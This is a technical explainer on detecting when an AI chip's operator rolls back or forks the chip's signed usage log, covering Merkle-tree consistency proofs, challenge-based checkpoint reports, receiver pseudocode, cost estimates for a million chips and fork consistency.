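# Detecting Rollback of AI Chip Usage Logs by Remote Checkpointing

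## Chip usage logs and the rollback problem

Remote checkpointing is a way to detect whether the operator of an AI chip (the party that owns or runs it) has erased part of the chip's record of its own use. At regular intervals, the chip sends a short signed summary of the record, called a checkpoint, to an outside party such as the chip's vendor or a regulator. If the chip's record later conflicts with a checkpoint, somebody has probably restarted the chip from an old copy of the record. The method suits chips without protected memory that survives a power cut. These chips have to store their records on the operator's disks, and the operator may want to hide some of the use. The method's components come from older work on append-only logs and secure processors, but nobody appears to have published a design that combines them for AI chip usage logs.

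### Why a chip would record its own use

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialised in the large matrix multiplications of machine learning. Most of the literature on this subject discusses NVIDIA's H100. Training a leading model takes many thousands of these chips, and lawmakers now use the amount of computation as a stand-in for what a model can do. The EU AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (FLOPs, single steps of arithmetic on decimal numbers). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compared the approaches of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all three rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check.

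Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a developer with its own data centre that declares 80% of its computing serves customers and 20% goes to training, when the whole site is being used for one large training run. A record made by the chips could support or refute the declaration. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a think-tank report on building governance functions into hardware, describes the aim as verification, in which a chip's user makes a claim about its use and another party can check the claim without seeing the user's sensitive data. Chip vendors also have reasons to want usage records. NVIDIA's terms of service restrict the use of its gaming chips, but some customers have bought them in bulk and wired them together for AI training, according to O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms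 for Verifying Responsible AI Development*.

A usage log is an append-only record of this kind: the chip adds entries at the end and never changes earlier ones. The quantities worth recording are mostly ones that chips can already count. O'Gara and colleagues list several, with the activity that each one points to:

| Quantity | What it indicates |
|---|---|
| Uses of the floating-point units | High-accuracy matrix multiplication |
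| Volume of memory transfers | Movement of model weights, intermediate results and training data |
| Traffic on the fast links between chips | Training or running a model across several chips |
| Traffic to the host computer | Saving model snapshots, loading data |
| Energy, clock cycles | How hard the chip is working |

In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) prefers clock cycles as a single measure of chip usage. These are the ticks that pace a processor's work. Every AI chip counts them, they track running time closely, and a chip probably has several clocks whose readings it could compare to detect tampering. At an assumed two billion cycles per second, a chip runs through $7.2 \times 10^{12}$ cycles in an hour.

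The counters in today's chips are meant for debugging, and the user can reset them, so a trustworthy log needs meters that the user cannot alter. According to Ansari, on-chip metering still needs research and development.

The size of the log depends on how much each entry holds and how often entries are made. One line an hour is a trivial amount of data. A log that describes every kernel (a small program, one of many that an accelerator runs in sequence) is much larger. Petrie and Aarne estimate roughly ten kernels a second at a kilobyte each, which works out at 864 megabytes a day, or about 26 gigabytes in thirty days. They want room for months of such logs on site, and suggest that the records could stay there unless they are needed to investigate an incident, like those in an aircraft's flight recorder. They also suggest running improved detection software over old logs to look for breaches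 that earlier software missed. An operator who expects this has a motive to erase entries that nobody has yet found suspicious.

### Hashes, signatures and trees

Two standard cryptographic tools, hash functions and digital signatures, make a log hard to alter even on a disk that an adversary controls. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, typically 256 bits. Changing a single bit of the input gives an unrelated output, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. With a digital signature, the holder of a private key signs data, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to exactly those data.

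Take a log with four hourly entries. In the first two hours the chip did little, 0.7 and 0.9 trillion cycles. In the third and fourth it ran flat out, at 7.2 trillion each. Call the entries $e_1$ to $e_4$ and the hash function $H$. A hash chain folds each entry into the hash of everything before it:

$h_1 = H(e_1)$, $h_2 = H(h_1 \| e_2)$, $h_3 = H(h_2 \| e_3)$, $h_4 = H(h_3 \| e_4)$,

where $\|$ means joining two strings end to end. The last value, $h_4$, depends on all four entries. Change the third and $h_3$ changes, and with it $h_4$. The drawback is that a checker who wants to confirm one early entry has to recompute the chain from there to the end.

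A Merkle tree combines the hashes in pairs instead. The chip computes $a = H(e_1)$, $b = H(e_2)$, $c = H(e_3)$ and $d = H(e_4)$, then $p = H(a \| b)$ and $q = H(c \| d)$, and finally the root $r = H(p \| q)$. To prove that $e_3$ is in the log, the operator provides $e_3$, $d$ and $p$. The checker computes $c$, then $q$, then the root, and compares the result with $r$. In a log of about a million entries, the same kind of proof takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The tree also allows short proofs that a later log contains an earlier one unchanged, which is why it matters for checkpoints.

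The log head consists of the root and the number of entries. It is a few dozen bytes long and commits to every entry in the log up to that number. The chip signs the head with a private key unique to that chip. Anyone can then check a copy of the log against the signed head.

A chip's signature means little unless the verifier knows what software produced it, which attestation can show. *The Forking Way* (Wilde, Gruel and colleagues, 2024) describes how attestation works for processors. A trusted component of the machine hashes the running code and the machine's configuration, then signs the hash. A remote verifier checks the signature with a public key that usually comes from the manufacturer. The attested code often runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the processor that the hardware isolates from all other software, including the operating system. A TEE can also store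 data on an ordinary disk by sealing it, which means encrypting it under a key that only the same code on the same machine can obtain.

### Restoring an old copy

None of this lets a chip check whether a stored log is the latest one. The chip's working memory is erased when the power goes off, so to continue its log after a restart, it must save the log and its signed head somewhere else. If the chip has no protected memory of its own, the only place to save them is the operator's disk. Suppose the operator in the example wants to remove the two busy hours from the log.

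1. After the second hour the chip writes its state to disk: two entries and a signed head for size 2. The operator makes a copy.
2. The chip runs for two more hours and writes a new state with four entries and a signed head for size 4.
3. The operator cuts the power, deletes the new state and puts the copy from step 1 in its place.
4. The chip starts up with its genuine firmware, loads the state it finds, recomputes the root and checks the signature. Everything is in order, because the chip really did sign that head two hours earlier.
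5. The chip carries on. Its next entry becomes the third in the log, and it signs a new head for size 3.

The log now accounts for 1.6 trillion cycles up to the restart, but the chip actually ran 16 trillion. The operator has hidden 90 per cent of the work without breaking any cryptography or forging anything. Restarting the chip from an older, validly signed copy of its log state is called rollback. It creates two signed histories, the discarded one with four entries and the new one with a different third entry. Neither extends the other, and such a pair is called a fork. Other people may never see both histories, because the operator can delete whichever one it wants to hide.

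Petrie comes closest to stating the problem for AI chips. He discusses offline licensing, in which a chip stops working unless it holds an unused licence from a regulator, and so must keep a list of the licences it has used. He notes that signing the list would prevent trivial modifications but would not stop an owner from loading a past version. Encryption does not prevent this either. Wilde and colleagues make the point about sealing, which protects the secrecy and integrity of a program's stored state but does not ensure that the program receives the latest version. When the protected program fetches its state from disk, the operating system can supply last week's ciphertext, and the program cannot tell it from today's.

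The word "rollback" is also used for firmware. The makers of many chips, including the H100, advertise rollback protection, which means that the chip stores a minimum version number to stop the owner from installing old firmware with known vulnerabilities. This protects the program that writes the log but doesn't protect the log itself, although the memory that holds the version number could in principle also hold data for protecting the log.

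### Other ways to falsify the record

An operator who wants to hide usage has other options, which call for different defences. The crudest is to edit an entry. If the operator rewrites the third hour as 0.2 trillion cycles, then $c$, $q$ and the root all change, the signature no longer matches, and anyone who checks the log can detect the edit. Signatures expose every edit of this kind as long as the key is safe.

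An operator can withhold the log without altering it by unplugging the network cable or not answering requests. The receiver then learns only that nothing has arrived, but a broken router would have the same effect, so someone has to decide how much silence to accept.

Running two copies of one chip identity is more closely related to rollback. Wilde and colleagues call this cloning, and they treat cloning and rollback as the two ways to create a fork. The attacker starts the same protected program twice on the same machine and feeds each instance different inputs. Both instances can open the same sealed data, and an outsider cannot tell which one is replying. The attacker doesn't need a restart or an old copy of the data. Wilde and colleagues found that defences against rollback often overlook cloning. For example, an earlier survey had judged the blockchain system FastKitten safe from forking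 by rollback, but they forked it by cloning. For a usage log stored in the chip's own firmware, cloning would seem to require either extracting the signing key and putting it in a second device, or firmware that allows two logging processes to run at the same time.

An attacker who feeds the meter false readings corrupts the data before any log entry exists. Petrie mentions tampering with the signal wires that carry the measurements, which he considers hard to prevent in general; comparing several meters makes the tampering more laborious. The resulting log is complete and correctly signed, but its data is wrong. Comparing log heads later cannot reveal this, because the heads commit to the false data.

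### Keeping a number in the chip

There are two broad responses to rollback. One is to prevent it by giving the chip a small memory that the operator cannot wind back. This usually holds a monotonic counter, a number that can only increase and that persists without power. Each time the chip saves its log, it raises the counter and writes the new value into the saved state before signing it. On restart, it compares the value in the saved state with the counter. In the example, the old copy might carry the number 2 while the counter stands at 4, so the chip does not continue. The log can stay on the operator's disk, since only the number needs protection. Petrie and Aarne's design also calls for a secure memory that reveals changes in a larger memory they only partly trust.

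Flash memory, the kind in memory cards, is the obvious place to store the number, but O'Gara and colleagues explain that writing to it is slow and frequent writing wears it out. If a cell tolerates 100,000 rewrites (a round figure for illustration), a counter that advances once an hour uses 43,800 of them in five years, while one that advances every second wears out the cell in 28 hours.

The chip has to save its count at intervals, so an operator can keep use off the record by cutting the power just before a save. If the chip keeps a running count in working memory and copies it to flash every hour, an operator who cuts the power in the fifty-ninth minute of each hour will stop the stored count from ever increasing. O'Gara and colleagues propose a capacitor that would hold enough charge to copy the latest count to flash as the power fails. They also mention raising the count by a fixed amount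 at every start. Raising it by a full hour would make the trick pointless, but each reboot would also add as much as an hour of fictitious use to an honest operator's count.

Using a counter to guard a log has another weakness, because the chip must write to both the counter and the disk, and power can fail between the two writes. If the chip updates the counter first and loses power before the disk write finishes, it will later reject its own newest log even though nobody has tampered with it. If the chip writes to the disk first, it has to accept a log that is one step out of sync with the counter, so for that step both the old and new copies pass the check.

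Experience with ordinary processors suggests that counter speed can matter too. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) measured an average of 60 milliseconds to advance the counter that came with Intel's SGX, a widely used TEE. That delay is negligible for hourly entries, but ten entries a second would take up 600 milliseconds of each second unless the chip saved them in batches. *CRISP* (2024), a design for protecting cloud storage against rollback, calls the SGX counter impractical because of its speed and usage limits, and uses a counter in a separate memory device instead.

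An alternative to flash is to burn a fuse for each step, since nobody can restore a burnt fuse. But fuses are scarce. Petrie guesses that an existing chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits. A hundred bits spread over five years would allow one step every 18 days, and a rollback within those 18 days would go unnoticed. New chips could carry more. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) allocates 2,000 one-time bits for daily licences over five years, but he warns that writing them depends on an external high-voltage source that an attacker might disable.

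Flash is hard to build into an AI chip because manufacturers make accelerators on the most advanced production processes, and flash has not kept up with those. Semiconductor Engineering's *Embedded Flash Scaling Limits* reported a common expectation in the industry that embedded flash would stop at the 28- or 22-nanometre generation, whereas Petrie puts AI accelerators below 7 nanometres. IEEE CAS's *Overview of Embedded Nonvolatile Memories for Automotive and IoT Applications* attributes the limit to the structure of the standard flash cell. The usual workaround is a separate flash chip, on the board or in the same package, but an operator can read, copy and rewrite an ordinary flash chip on the board.

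NVIDIA states that its H100 AI chip has firmware rollback protection, and Petrie infers from this that the chip must have some secure non-volatile memory to hold the version number. The public documents do not specify how much of that memory is free.

### Letting someone else remember

The other response is to detect rollback. The operator can still restore an old copy of the log, but an outside party keeps the chip's earlier reports and can notice when a later one contradicts them. Petrie proposes something similar for licences. Each time a chip without secure memory starts, it would send the regulator a new request containing random data and wait for a signed reply, so it wouldn't need a local list of old licences. His later off-switch design goes further by not storing the allowance, which starts at zero whenever the power comes on.

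Losing earlier state is harmless in those designs because a licence concerns future use. A usage log records past use, so an auditor would have little use for one that began afresh every time the chip started. If the chip cannot guarantee that its copy of the history is current, the receiver must hold enough of that history to detect a substitution. Unlike a working counter, detection does not prevent the chip from running from a stale copy. The chip will do so until someone compares the heads, and possibly afterwards.

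### What the scheme assumes

Remote checkpointing depends on three assumptions. The first is that the signing key stays in the chip. An operator who extracted it could sign any history, so O'Gara and colleagues recommend generating the key pair on the device and registering only the public half. The second is that the firmware is genuine, which secure boot (a check of the manufacturer's signature at start-up) and attestation are supposed to establish. The third is that the operator controls everything else, including the power supply and when it fails, the contents of the disk, and every message that enters or leaves. The operator can drop, delay or repeat messages, and can keep a copy of every state the chip has ever signed. Wilde and colleagues describe the usual model for TEEs similarly, with trusted hardware inside an otherwise hostile machine.

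The assumptions about the key and the firmware favor the defender. CNAS cautions that commercial versions of these security features are typically not designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware, and Petrie and Aarne describe how a well-timed voltage glitch can make a chip accept unsigned firmware during secure boot. An operator who can do that does not need rollback, because the altered firmware can leave the busy hours out of the log. Checkpointing likewise accepts meter readings as the chip records them and protects them only from later changes.

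## How a checkpoint is sent and checked, and which rollbacks it exposes

The closest published design to remote checkpointing for AI chips is *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), an unfinished single-author draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. The design is meant for organisations that want to keep records such as software build attestations private, yet show others that they have not deleted any. These organisations keep the log themselves and send out signed checkpoints.

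A chip needs a slightly different arrangement, mainly because after a power cut it cannot reliably determine which checkpoint was its last. The version below combines Mih's checkpoint with a challenge from remote attestation and the checking rules of public transparency logs. Its worked numbers are illustrative.

### One exchange

Suppose the receiver already holds a checkpoint from a chip whose log has grown since then.

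1. The receiver picks a random number, called the challenge, and sends it to the chip along with the log size it has on record.
2. The chip saves its current log state to the operator's disk.
3. The chip fills in a report with the fields in the table below and signs it with its private key.
4. The operator's host computer attaches a consistency proof, a short list of hashes showing that the log still begins with the entries the receiver's stored head covers.
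5. The receiver runs its checks. If the report passes, the receiver replaces its stored head with the new one and returns a signed receipt.
6. The chip adds the receipt to its log as the next entry.

| Field | Bytes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | 32 | Selects the right public key and stored record |
| Firmware measurement | 32 | Hash of the code that writes the log |
| Log size $n$ | 8 | Number of entries |
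| Root of the tree | 32 | Commits to all $n$ entries |
| Cumulative meter reading | 8 | Clock cycles since the log began |
| Time since boot | 8 | Shows whether the chip has restarted recently |
| Challenge | 32 | Shows that the signature is new |
| Signature | 64 | Covers all the fields above |

O'Gara and colleagues' proposal for compute accounting already has the chip sign its meter readings with a device-specific key. The log size and root tie each reading to a history. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), a specification for public logs of website certificates, uses a similar signed message with a timestamp, size and root. Mih's checkpoint also includes the previous checkpoint's size and commitment. A chip that has just restarted can only copy those values from whatever state the operator gave it, so in this design the receiver supplies the earlier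 size from its own records.

The chip saves its state before it signs because otherwise an ordinary power cut could look like cheating. If the chip signed a head for 1,040 entries when only 1,030 had reached the disk, and then lost power, it would restart with 1,030 and the receiver would see a log that had shrunk. The receiver must likewise save each new checkpoint before replying to it, as the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* requires of outside parties that countersign the heads of public logs.

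The operator's computer can calculate the consistency proof without being trusted. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, point out that such proofs need no signature, because a proof is valid if it connects the two heads. The chip only has to hold the hashes of the completed parts of its tree. A log of just under $2^{20}$ entries has at most 20 of these hashes, which take up 640 bytes of working memory.

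The cumulative meter reading is optional. Mih notes that a checkpoint in the CLL design reveals only the log's size and how often it reports. Adding the meter reading also shows the receiver how hard the chip worked between reports. A regulator may want that information, but a cloud company may consider it confidential. Crosby and Wallach describe an extension that could build the total into the tree, in which each node carries a hash and a summary of everything below it. If the summary is a sum of clock cycles, the root commits to the total, and an auditor who later obtains part of the log can check how much that part contributed.

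The receipt helps date the entries without relying on the chip's clock. If the receiver signs a receipt at noon, the entries covered by that checkpoint existed before noon. Entries that follow the receipt in the log must have been written after noon, because the operator could not have known the receiver's signature in advance. The receipt also gives the operator proof that it reported, in case the receiver loses its records or denies getting the report.

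### Why the receiver sends a challenge

Without a challenge, the operator could answer this hour's request with last week's report. If the receiver holds a head for 1,000 entries, the operator could resend the same signed report every hour. The size and root would match the receiver's record each time, so the chip would look idle even if it were running at full speed. The operator could also delay every report by a day. The receiver would see a log that grew normally, and the operator would always have a day to decide whether to keep the latest entries.

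The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a general framework for devices that prove their condition to a remote party, describes three ways to establish that a report is recent, including signed timestamps and nonces. A signed timestamp requires a trustworthy, synchronised clock, and in many TEEs the only clock is outside the protected area. A nonce, an unpredictable number that the receiver sends as a challenge, requires no clock on the device. If the signed report contains the nonce, the chip must have signed it after the receiver generated that number.

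The third method uses an epoch ID, a value that a distributor sends out periodically and that many devices can use at once. With a million chips, the receiver would not have to track a million separate challenges. The timing would be less precise, however, because the receiver would only know that the chip signed after the current epoch began. With hourly epochs, the operator could hold a report back for most of an hour.

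None of these methods shows that the log is current. The IETF document warns that a device may have produced the values in a report long before signing them, and it leaves the signer to ensure they are still up to date. A chip restarted from an old copy cannot do that, and it will answer a new challenge with a valid signature over the old log. The challenge lets the receiver reject old messages, but the receiver can detect an old state only by comparing the reported head with heads it stored earlier.

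### Proving that a later log contains an earlier one

The receiver has two heads but none of the entries, and it must check whether the later log begins with the entries of the earlier one. Crosby and Wallach designed a tree for this check, assuming that nobody trusts the party that keeps the log. In their scheme, an auditor requests a proof that links a head on one fork to a head on the other. No such proof exists, so the request exposes the rollback. Laurie and colleagues use essentially the same tree, with a different rule for sizes that are not powers of two.

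Their specification works through a tree with seven entries. Write $M_{i:j}$ for the hash that covers entries $i$ to $j$, and $M_i$ for the hash of a single entry. With three entries, the root is

$M_{1:3} = H(M_{1:2} \| M_3)$.

Suppose the receiver stores this root and the log then grows to seven entries. The tree now contains

$M_{3:4} = H(M_3 \| M_4)$, $M_{1:4} = H(M_{1:2} \| M_{3:4})$ and $M_{5:7} = H(M_{5:6} \| M_7)$,

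with the new root $M_{1:7} = H(M_{1:4} \| M_{5:7})$.

The consistency proof from size 3 to size 7 consists of four hashes, $M_3$, $M_4$, $M_{1:2}$ and $M_{5:7}$. The receiver makes two calculations with them:

- It computes $H(M_{1:2} \| M_3)$ and compares the result with the root it stored at size 3.
- It computes $M_{3:4}$ from $M_3$ and $M_4$, then $M_{1:4}$, then $M_{1:7}$, and compares the result with the root the chip has just signed.

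Both calculations use $M_{1:2}$ and $M_3$. If both results match, the first three entries are the same in the two logs, and the receiver has not seen any of them. The proof from size 4 is shorter, because the stored root $M_{1:4}$ is itself a node of the new tree and the receiver needs only $M_{5:7}$. From size 6 the proof takes three hashes. (A real implementation also puts one byte in front of entries and a different byte in front of pairs before hashing, so that nobody can pass off an interior node as an entry.)

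Suppose the operator restores the chip to two entries, and the chip then logs a different third entry on its way to seven. The new root now depends on a different hash, $M_3'$. A proof containing the original $M_3$ passes only the first calculation, and one containing $M_3'$ passes only the second. To pass both, the operator would have to find two inputs with the same hash.

The simpler hash chain can provide the same assurance, but its proof has to include every entry added since the last checkpoint. In an extreme case described by Crosby and Wallach, a hash chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that a randomly chosen event belongs to a log of 80 million events, while their prototype returned a proof of about 3 kilobytes. The gap is much smaller when the receiver gets a checkpoint every hour, as the following estimates show. They assume a five-year-old log, 32-byte hashes and 32 bytes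 per chain entry.

| Rate of entries | Log size after five years | Chain, per hourly report | Tree, per hourly report (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One an hour | 44,000 | 32 bytes | 544 bytes |
| One a minute | 2.6 million | 1.9 kB | 736 bytes |
| Ten a second | 1.6 billion | 1.15 MB | 1,024 bytes |

The chain has less overhead for a log that gains one line an hour, but the tree is better for detailed logs and for chips that resume reporting after a long gap.

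### The receiver's algorithm

For each chip, the receiver stores a public key and the size, root, meter total and time of the last accepted checkpoint. The size is zero at enrolment. The pseudocode below is adapted mainly from the witness protocol and adds the challenge, firmware and meter checks.

```
TO REQUEST A CHECKPOINT from chip id:
    c := new random 32-byte number
    remember c and the time of sending
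    send (c, stored.size)

ON RECEIVING report R, signature s, proof P:
 1  if s does not verify under the key for R.id:     reject
 2  if R.challenge is unknown, used or too old:      reject
 3  if R.firmware is not an approved version:        reject, flag
 4  save R and s permanently

    begin atomic step
 5  if R.size < stored.size:                         ROLLBACK
 6  if R.size = stored.size and R.root != stored.root:

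FORK
 7  if R.size > stored.size > 0 and P does not link
       the stored head to the new head:              UNRESOLVED
 8  if R.meter < stored.meter:                       METER ERROR
 9  stored := (R.size, R.root, R.meter, now)
10  mark the challenge as used
    end atomic step

11  return a signed receipt for (R, now)

Any result in capitals stops the procedure:
no update of the stored head and no receipt.
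```

Lines 5 to 10 have to run as one indivisible step. The witness protocol explains why with a race between two requests. If reports for sizes 1,100 and 1,200 arrive together, the receiver may check both against a stored size of 1,000 and accept both. If it then saves 1,200 first and 1,100 second, it has rolled back its own record, and the operator can erase the last hundred log entries without contradicting that record. Restoring the receiver's database from an old backup would roll back the records for every chip at once. The receipts in the chips' logs would then help to show what the receiver had lost.

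A failed proof at line 7 may come from faulty host software rather than an altered log. Mih requires a witness to treat a failed continuity check as evidence that somebody has altered the log, never as an error to retry. For chips, it seems safe to be less strict and let the host submit another proof for the same signed head, because no number of attempts will produce a valid proof between two conflicting heads. But the receiver must keep the signed head that failed. Otherwise, the operator could restore the original log state, send a new report from it, and blame the failure on a glitch.

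For clearer evidence, the receiver could ask the chip to sign the root that its current log had when it was the stored size. Crosby and Wallach's tree lets the host reconstruct the root of any earlier version, and the chip can check that root before signing it. Two different signed roots for the same size prove a fork to anyone with the chip's public key.

The receiver also tolerates lost messages. If a receipt is lost, the receiver may have size 1,200 on record while the chip's last record of an accepted checkpoint is at 1,000. The next request includes the size 1,200, and the proof has to start there. In the witness protocol, a client that starts from the wrong size gets an error containing the right size and can retry. Telling the operator the stored size reveals how far back a rollback could go without being detected, but an operator who forwards all the messages already knows that.

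### Rolling back from 1,500 entries

Suppose the receiver's last accepted checkpoint covers 1,000 entries. The chip's log has since grown to 1,500 entries without another checkpoint getting through, and the operator has kept copies of every earlier state.

The receiver holds a head covering 1,000 entries when the operator restores an 800-entry copy of the log and lets the chip run on to 1,200. The chip's new entries 801 to 1,000 differ from the ones the receiver's head covers. When the chip signs a head for 1,200 entries, the host cannot produce a consistency proof from the head for 1,000, so the check exposes the fork.

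Suppose instead that the operator restores the copy with 1,000 entries, and the chip runs on to 1,100. The first 1,000 entries match those the receiver knows about, so the proof is valid and the receiver accepts the new head. The original entries 1,001 to 1,500 are gone, and nothing the receiver has contradicts the new log. If the chip had logged the receipt for the checkpoint at 1,000, that receipt is gone too, but a missing receipt could also mean that a message was lost. The operator could also keep the receipt by restoring the state at 1,001, just after the chip logged it.

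| Restored to | Size at next report | What the receiver finds | Original entries erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 850 | Log is smaller than before | 700 |
| 800 | 1,000 | Same size, different root | 700 |
| 800 | 1,200 | No valid proof from 1,000 | 700 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | Valid extension | 500 |
| 1,300 | 1,350 | Valid extension | 200 |

A single receiver detects only rollback to a state before the last checkpoint it accepted. If that checkpoint has size $c$ and the operator restores a state of size $m$, the next report will expose the rollback if $m < c$ and will pass if $m \geq c$. Mih's draft has the same limit. Under it, the owner of a log may not claim more for entries after the latest witnessed checkpoint than for a log with no witness. The number of entries at risk therefore depends on how often checkpoints get through, and a second receiver helps only if it holds a later head.

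When $m < c$, the check exposes a rollback only if the new entries differ from the old ones, and usage records can be very repetitive. Suppose each entry records only the hour's clock cycles, rounded to the nearest trillion, and the chip ran at full speed from entry 801 to entry 1,000. The operator restores the log to entry 800 and runs the chip at full speed for another 200 hours. The chip writes the same 200 entries again and computes the same root, so the log shows 200 hours of work instead of 400. An easy fix is to have the chip write a random number into the log each time it starts. The two histories then differ from entry 801 onwards, whatever the chip does next.

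The time-since-boot field narrows the remaining gap but does not close it. An operator has to restart the chip to load an old state. If a report arrives six hours after the last accepted one and the chip has been running for 30 hours, it was not restarted between the two reports, so no rollback occurred in that time. This assumes that the firmware loads log state only at start-up and that the chip's clock is reasonably accurate.

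If the operator restored the log recently, the receiver can ask why it has so few new entries. In the example, with one entry an hour, the chip worked for 500 hours after the checkpoint and for another 100 after the operator restored the log to 1,000 entries. The next report therefore arrives at least 600 hours after the last one but adds only 100 entries. The operator can say that the chip was switched off for the other 500 hours. The two checkpoints can't disprove this, but electricity bills or the logs of neighbouring chips might.

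### Shrunken logs, withheld heads and silence

A rollback is easiest to detect when the chip reports a smaller log than before. If it reports 850 entries after reporting 1,000, the receiver doesn't need a consistency proof, because an append-only log cannot shrink. The challenge shows that the chip signed the smaller head after the larger one, so the operator cannot explain the report as an old message that arrived late. The receiver still can't tell why the chip went back to an older state, and the cause may be innocent, such as restoring from a backup after a disk failure.

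A rollback is harder to detect when the operator withholds a signed head. Suppose the receiver sends a challenge when the chip has 1,500 entries, and the chip signs a report. The operator reads the report but doesn't forward it, restores the chip's state at 1,000 entries, and lets the chip answer a later challenge from there. The signed head for 1,500 conflicts with the new history, so if a copy survives on a forgotten backup or an employee hands one over, anyone with the chip's public key can prove the fork. But the receiver never saw that head, and the operator has a strong incentive to delete it.

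The receiver does see an unanswered challenge, followed by a report from a chip that has recently restarted. This means little if it happens once, but a chip that often misses a challenge and then restarts would deserve an inspection. Encrypting the reports so that only the receiver could read them would not help much, since the operator already knows what the chip was doing.

A chip might also never report again. The receiver then holds a valid head for 1,000 entries and no conflicting one, so comparing heads cannot reveal anything further. Mih proposes that the owner declare in advance the longest interval between checkpoints, so that a missing checkpoint counts as an event in itself. An idle chip could keep to this schedule by signing its old head again with a fresh challenge, just as Laurie and colleagues require a log with no new entries to sign its old root again with a fresh timestamp.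 But a chip without power cannot sign anything, so a missed deadline may mean only that the chip is broken, scrapped or stolen.

Until the receiver accepts a chip's first checkpoint, the operator can erase the whole log undetected, because the receiver has nothing to compare it with. Enrolling each chip at the factory, by recording its public key and the head of its empty or nearly empty log, would remove most of that opportunity if the chip must also report soon after delivery.

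### The cost for a million chips

The fields in the report, including the signature, take 216 bytes. Laurie and colleagues show that a consistency proof for a log of $n$ entries needs at most $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 1$ hashes. A log of $2^{20}$ entries, which takes about two years to fill at one entry a minute, therefore needs at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes. Together, the fields and the proof take at most 888 bytes, or about 0.9 kB, before network overhead.

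A million chips reporting hourly send 24 million reports a day. At about 0.9 kB each, that is roughly 22 GB a day. The average rate is 278 reports a second and about 2 megabits a second, less than a single video stream often uses. The computing load is also modest. Crosby and Wallach's 2009 prototype signed and logged 1,750 events a second on one processor core. Checking reports is different work, but of a similar order. If the chips all reported on the hour, the receiver would get a million reports at once, so it would make sense to spread the challenges out.

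In the other direction, each chip receives a challenge, the stored size and a receipt. If these take 144 bytes in total, they add about 3.5 GB a day.

How much storage the receiver needs depends on how much evidence it keeps. To run the algorithm, it needs only the latest head, key and readings for each chip, which take about 120 bytes per chip, or 120 MB for the million chips. Mih recommends keeping every checkpoint, since old ones can expose a forged history if somebody steals the signing key. Keeping all the signed reports without their proofs would take 5.2 GB a day, or 1.9 TB a year.

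At Petrie and Aarne's rate for kernel-level records, a million chips would produce 864 TB of logs a day, about 40,000 times the volume of the reports. Sending only the reports avoids uploading all that data, but it leaves the receiver with no log entries. If the operator destroys the log, the receiver can use the stored heads to verify a surviving copy but not to restore the entries.

Crosby and Wallach also describe a way to shorten the proofs. An auditor who checks the log regularly can store some of the hashes from the last proof, so the logger sends only the new ones. For a chip that adds sixty entries between reports, this would remove most of the 672 bytes.

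Post-quantum signatures, which are designed to resist attack by quantum computers, would make the reports larger. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft, addresses the same problem for website certificates, where these signatures increase the size of public logs. It lists the smallest signatures in current use as 64 bytes, the size assumed above. The witness protocol recommends ML-DSA-44, a post-quantum scheme whose signatures take 2,420 bytes. With these, each report grows to 3,244 bytes and the daily total to 78 GB, which is still only about 7 megabits a second. Receipts signed the same way would add another 60 GB a day, and a year of signed reports would take up about 23 TB.

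Some other post-quantum schemes, such as XMSS and LMS, would be a bad choice whatever their size. These two standard schemes, built from hash functions, sign each message with a new one-time key, so the signer must keep a record of which keys it has used. If the chip kept that record on the operator's disk, restoring an old copy would make the chip use the same one-time key for two different reports, which can give an attacker enough information to forge a third report.

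## Fork consistency and what it guarantees

A receiver that compares each new head with the last one it accepted protects only its own view of the log. If a vendor and a regulator both collect checkpoints from the same chip, the operator could keep two copies of the log state, one for each receiver. The operator could run the chip for twelve hours a day from the vendor's copy, cut the power, and run it for the other twelve from the regulator's copy. Each receiver would see a log that only grows, from a chip that seems to be off half the time. Both logs would pass every check, but each would record only half of the work.

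In 2002 David Mazières and Dennis Shasha addressed this problem in file storage by defining fork consistency, a property for files on an untrusted server. If the server hides one user's change from another, those two users can never again see each other's later changes without one of them detecting the fault. For the chip, this means the operator can keep the two logs apart indefinitely but can't merge them again without being detected.

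### Signed histories

Li, Krohn and colleagues (2004), in *Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)*, built a network file system with this property. They had public code repositories in mind, after an intruder broke into the main servers of the Debian Linux project in 2003. They explain the idea with a deliberately inefficient version, in which the server keeps a list of every read and write anyone has ever made. To do anything, a user downloads the whole list, checks the signatures, confirms that their own last operation is on it, adds the new operation and signs the result. Each signature covers the complete history up to that point.

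A server that cannot forge signatures can still omit operations. Suppose user A changes a file, and the server then gives user B the list without that change. B adds an operation and signs. A's list now ends with A's change where B's list has B's operation, so neither list is a prefix of the other. From then on, each user accepts only lists that contain their own operation in its original place. The server must therefore maintain two versions of the file system for as long as both users keep using it.

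The real SUNDR replaces the full history with hash trees over the files and a row of version numbers, one for each user. *Building Secure File Systems out of Byzantine Storage* shows how a fork appears in these numbers. Suppose two users start at version 1, and the first updates a file and signs the row (2, 1). The second user then signs (2, 2) if the server shows them the update, or (1, 2) if the server hides it. Neither (2, 1) nor (1, 2) is at least as large as the other in both positions, and an honest server never causes users to sign such a pair. Anyone who holds both signed rows can therefore prove the fork, just as two signed heads of the same size with different roots prove that a chip's log has forked.

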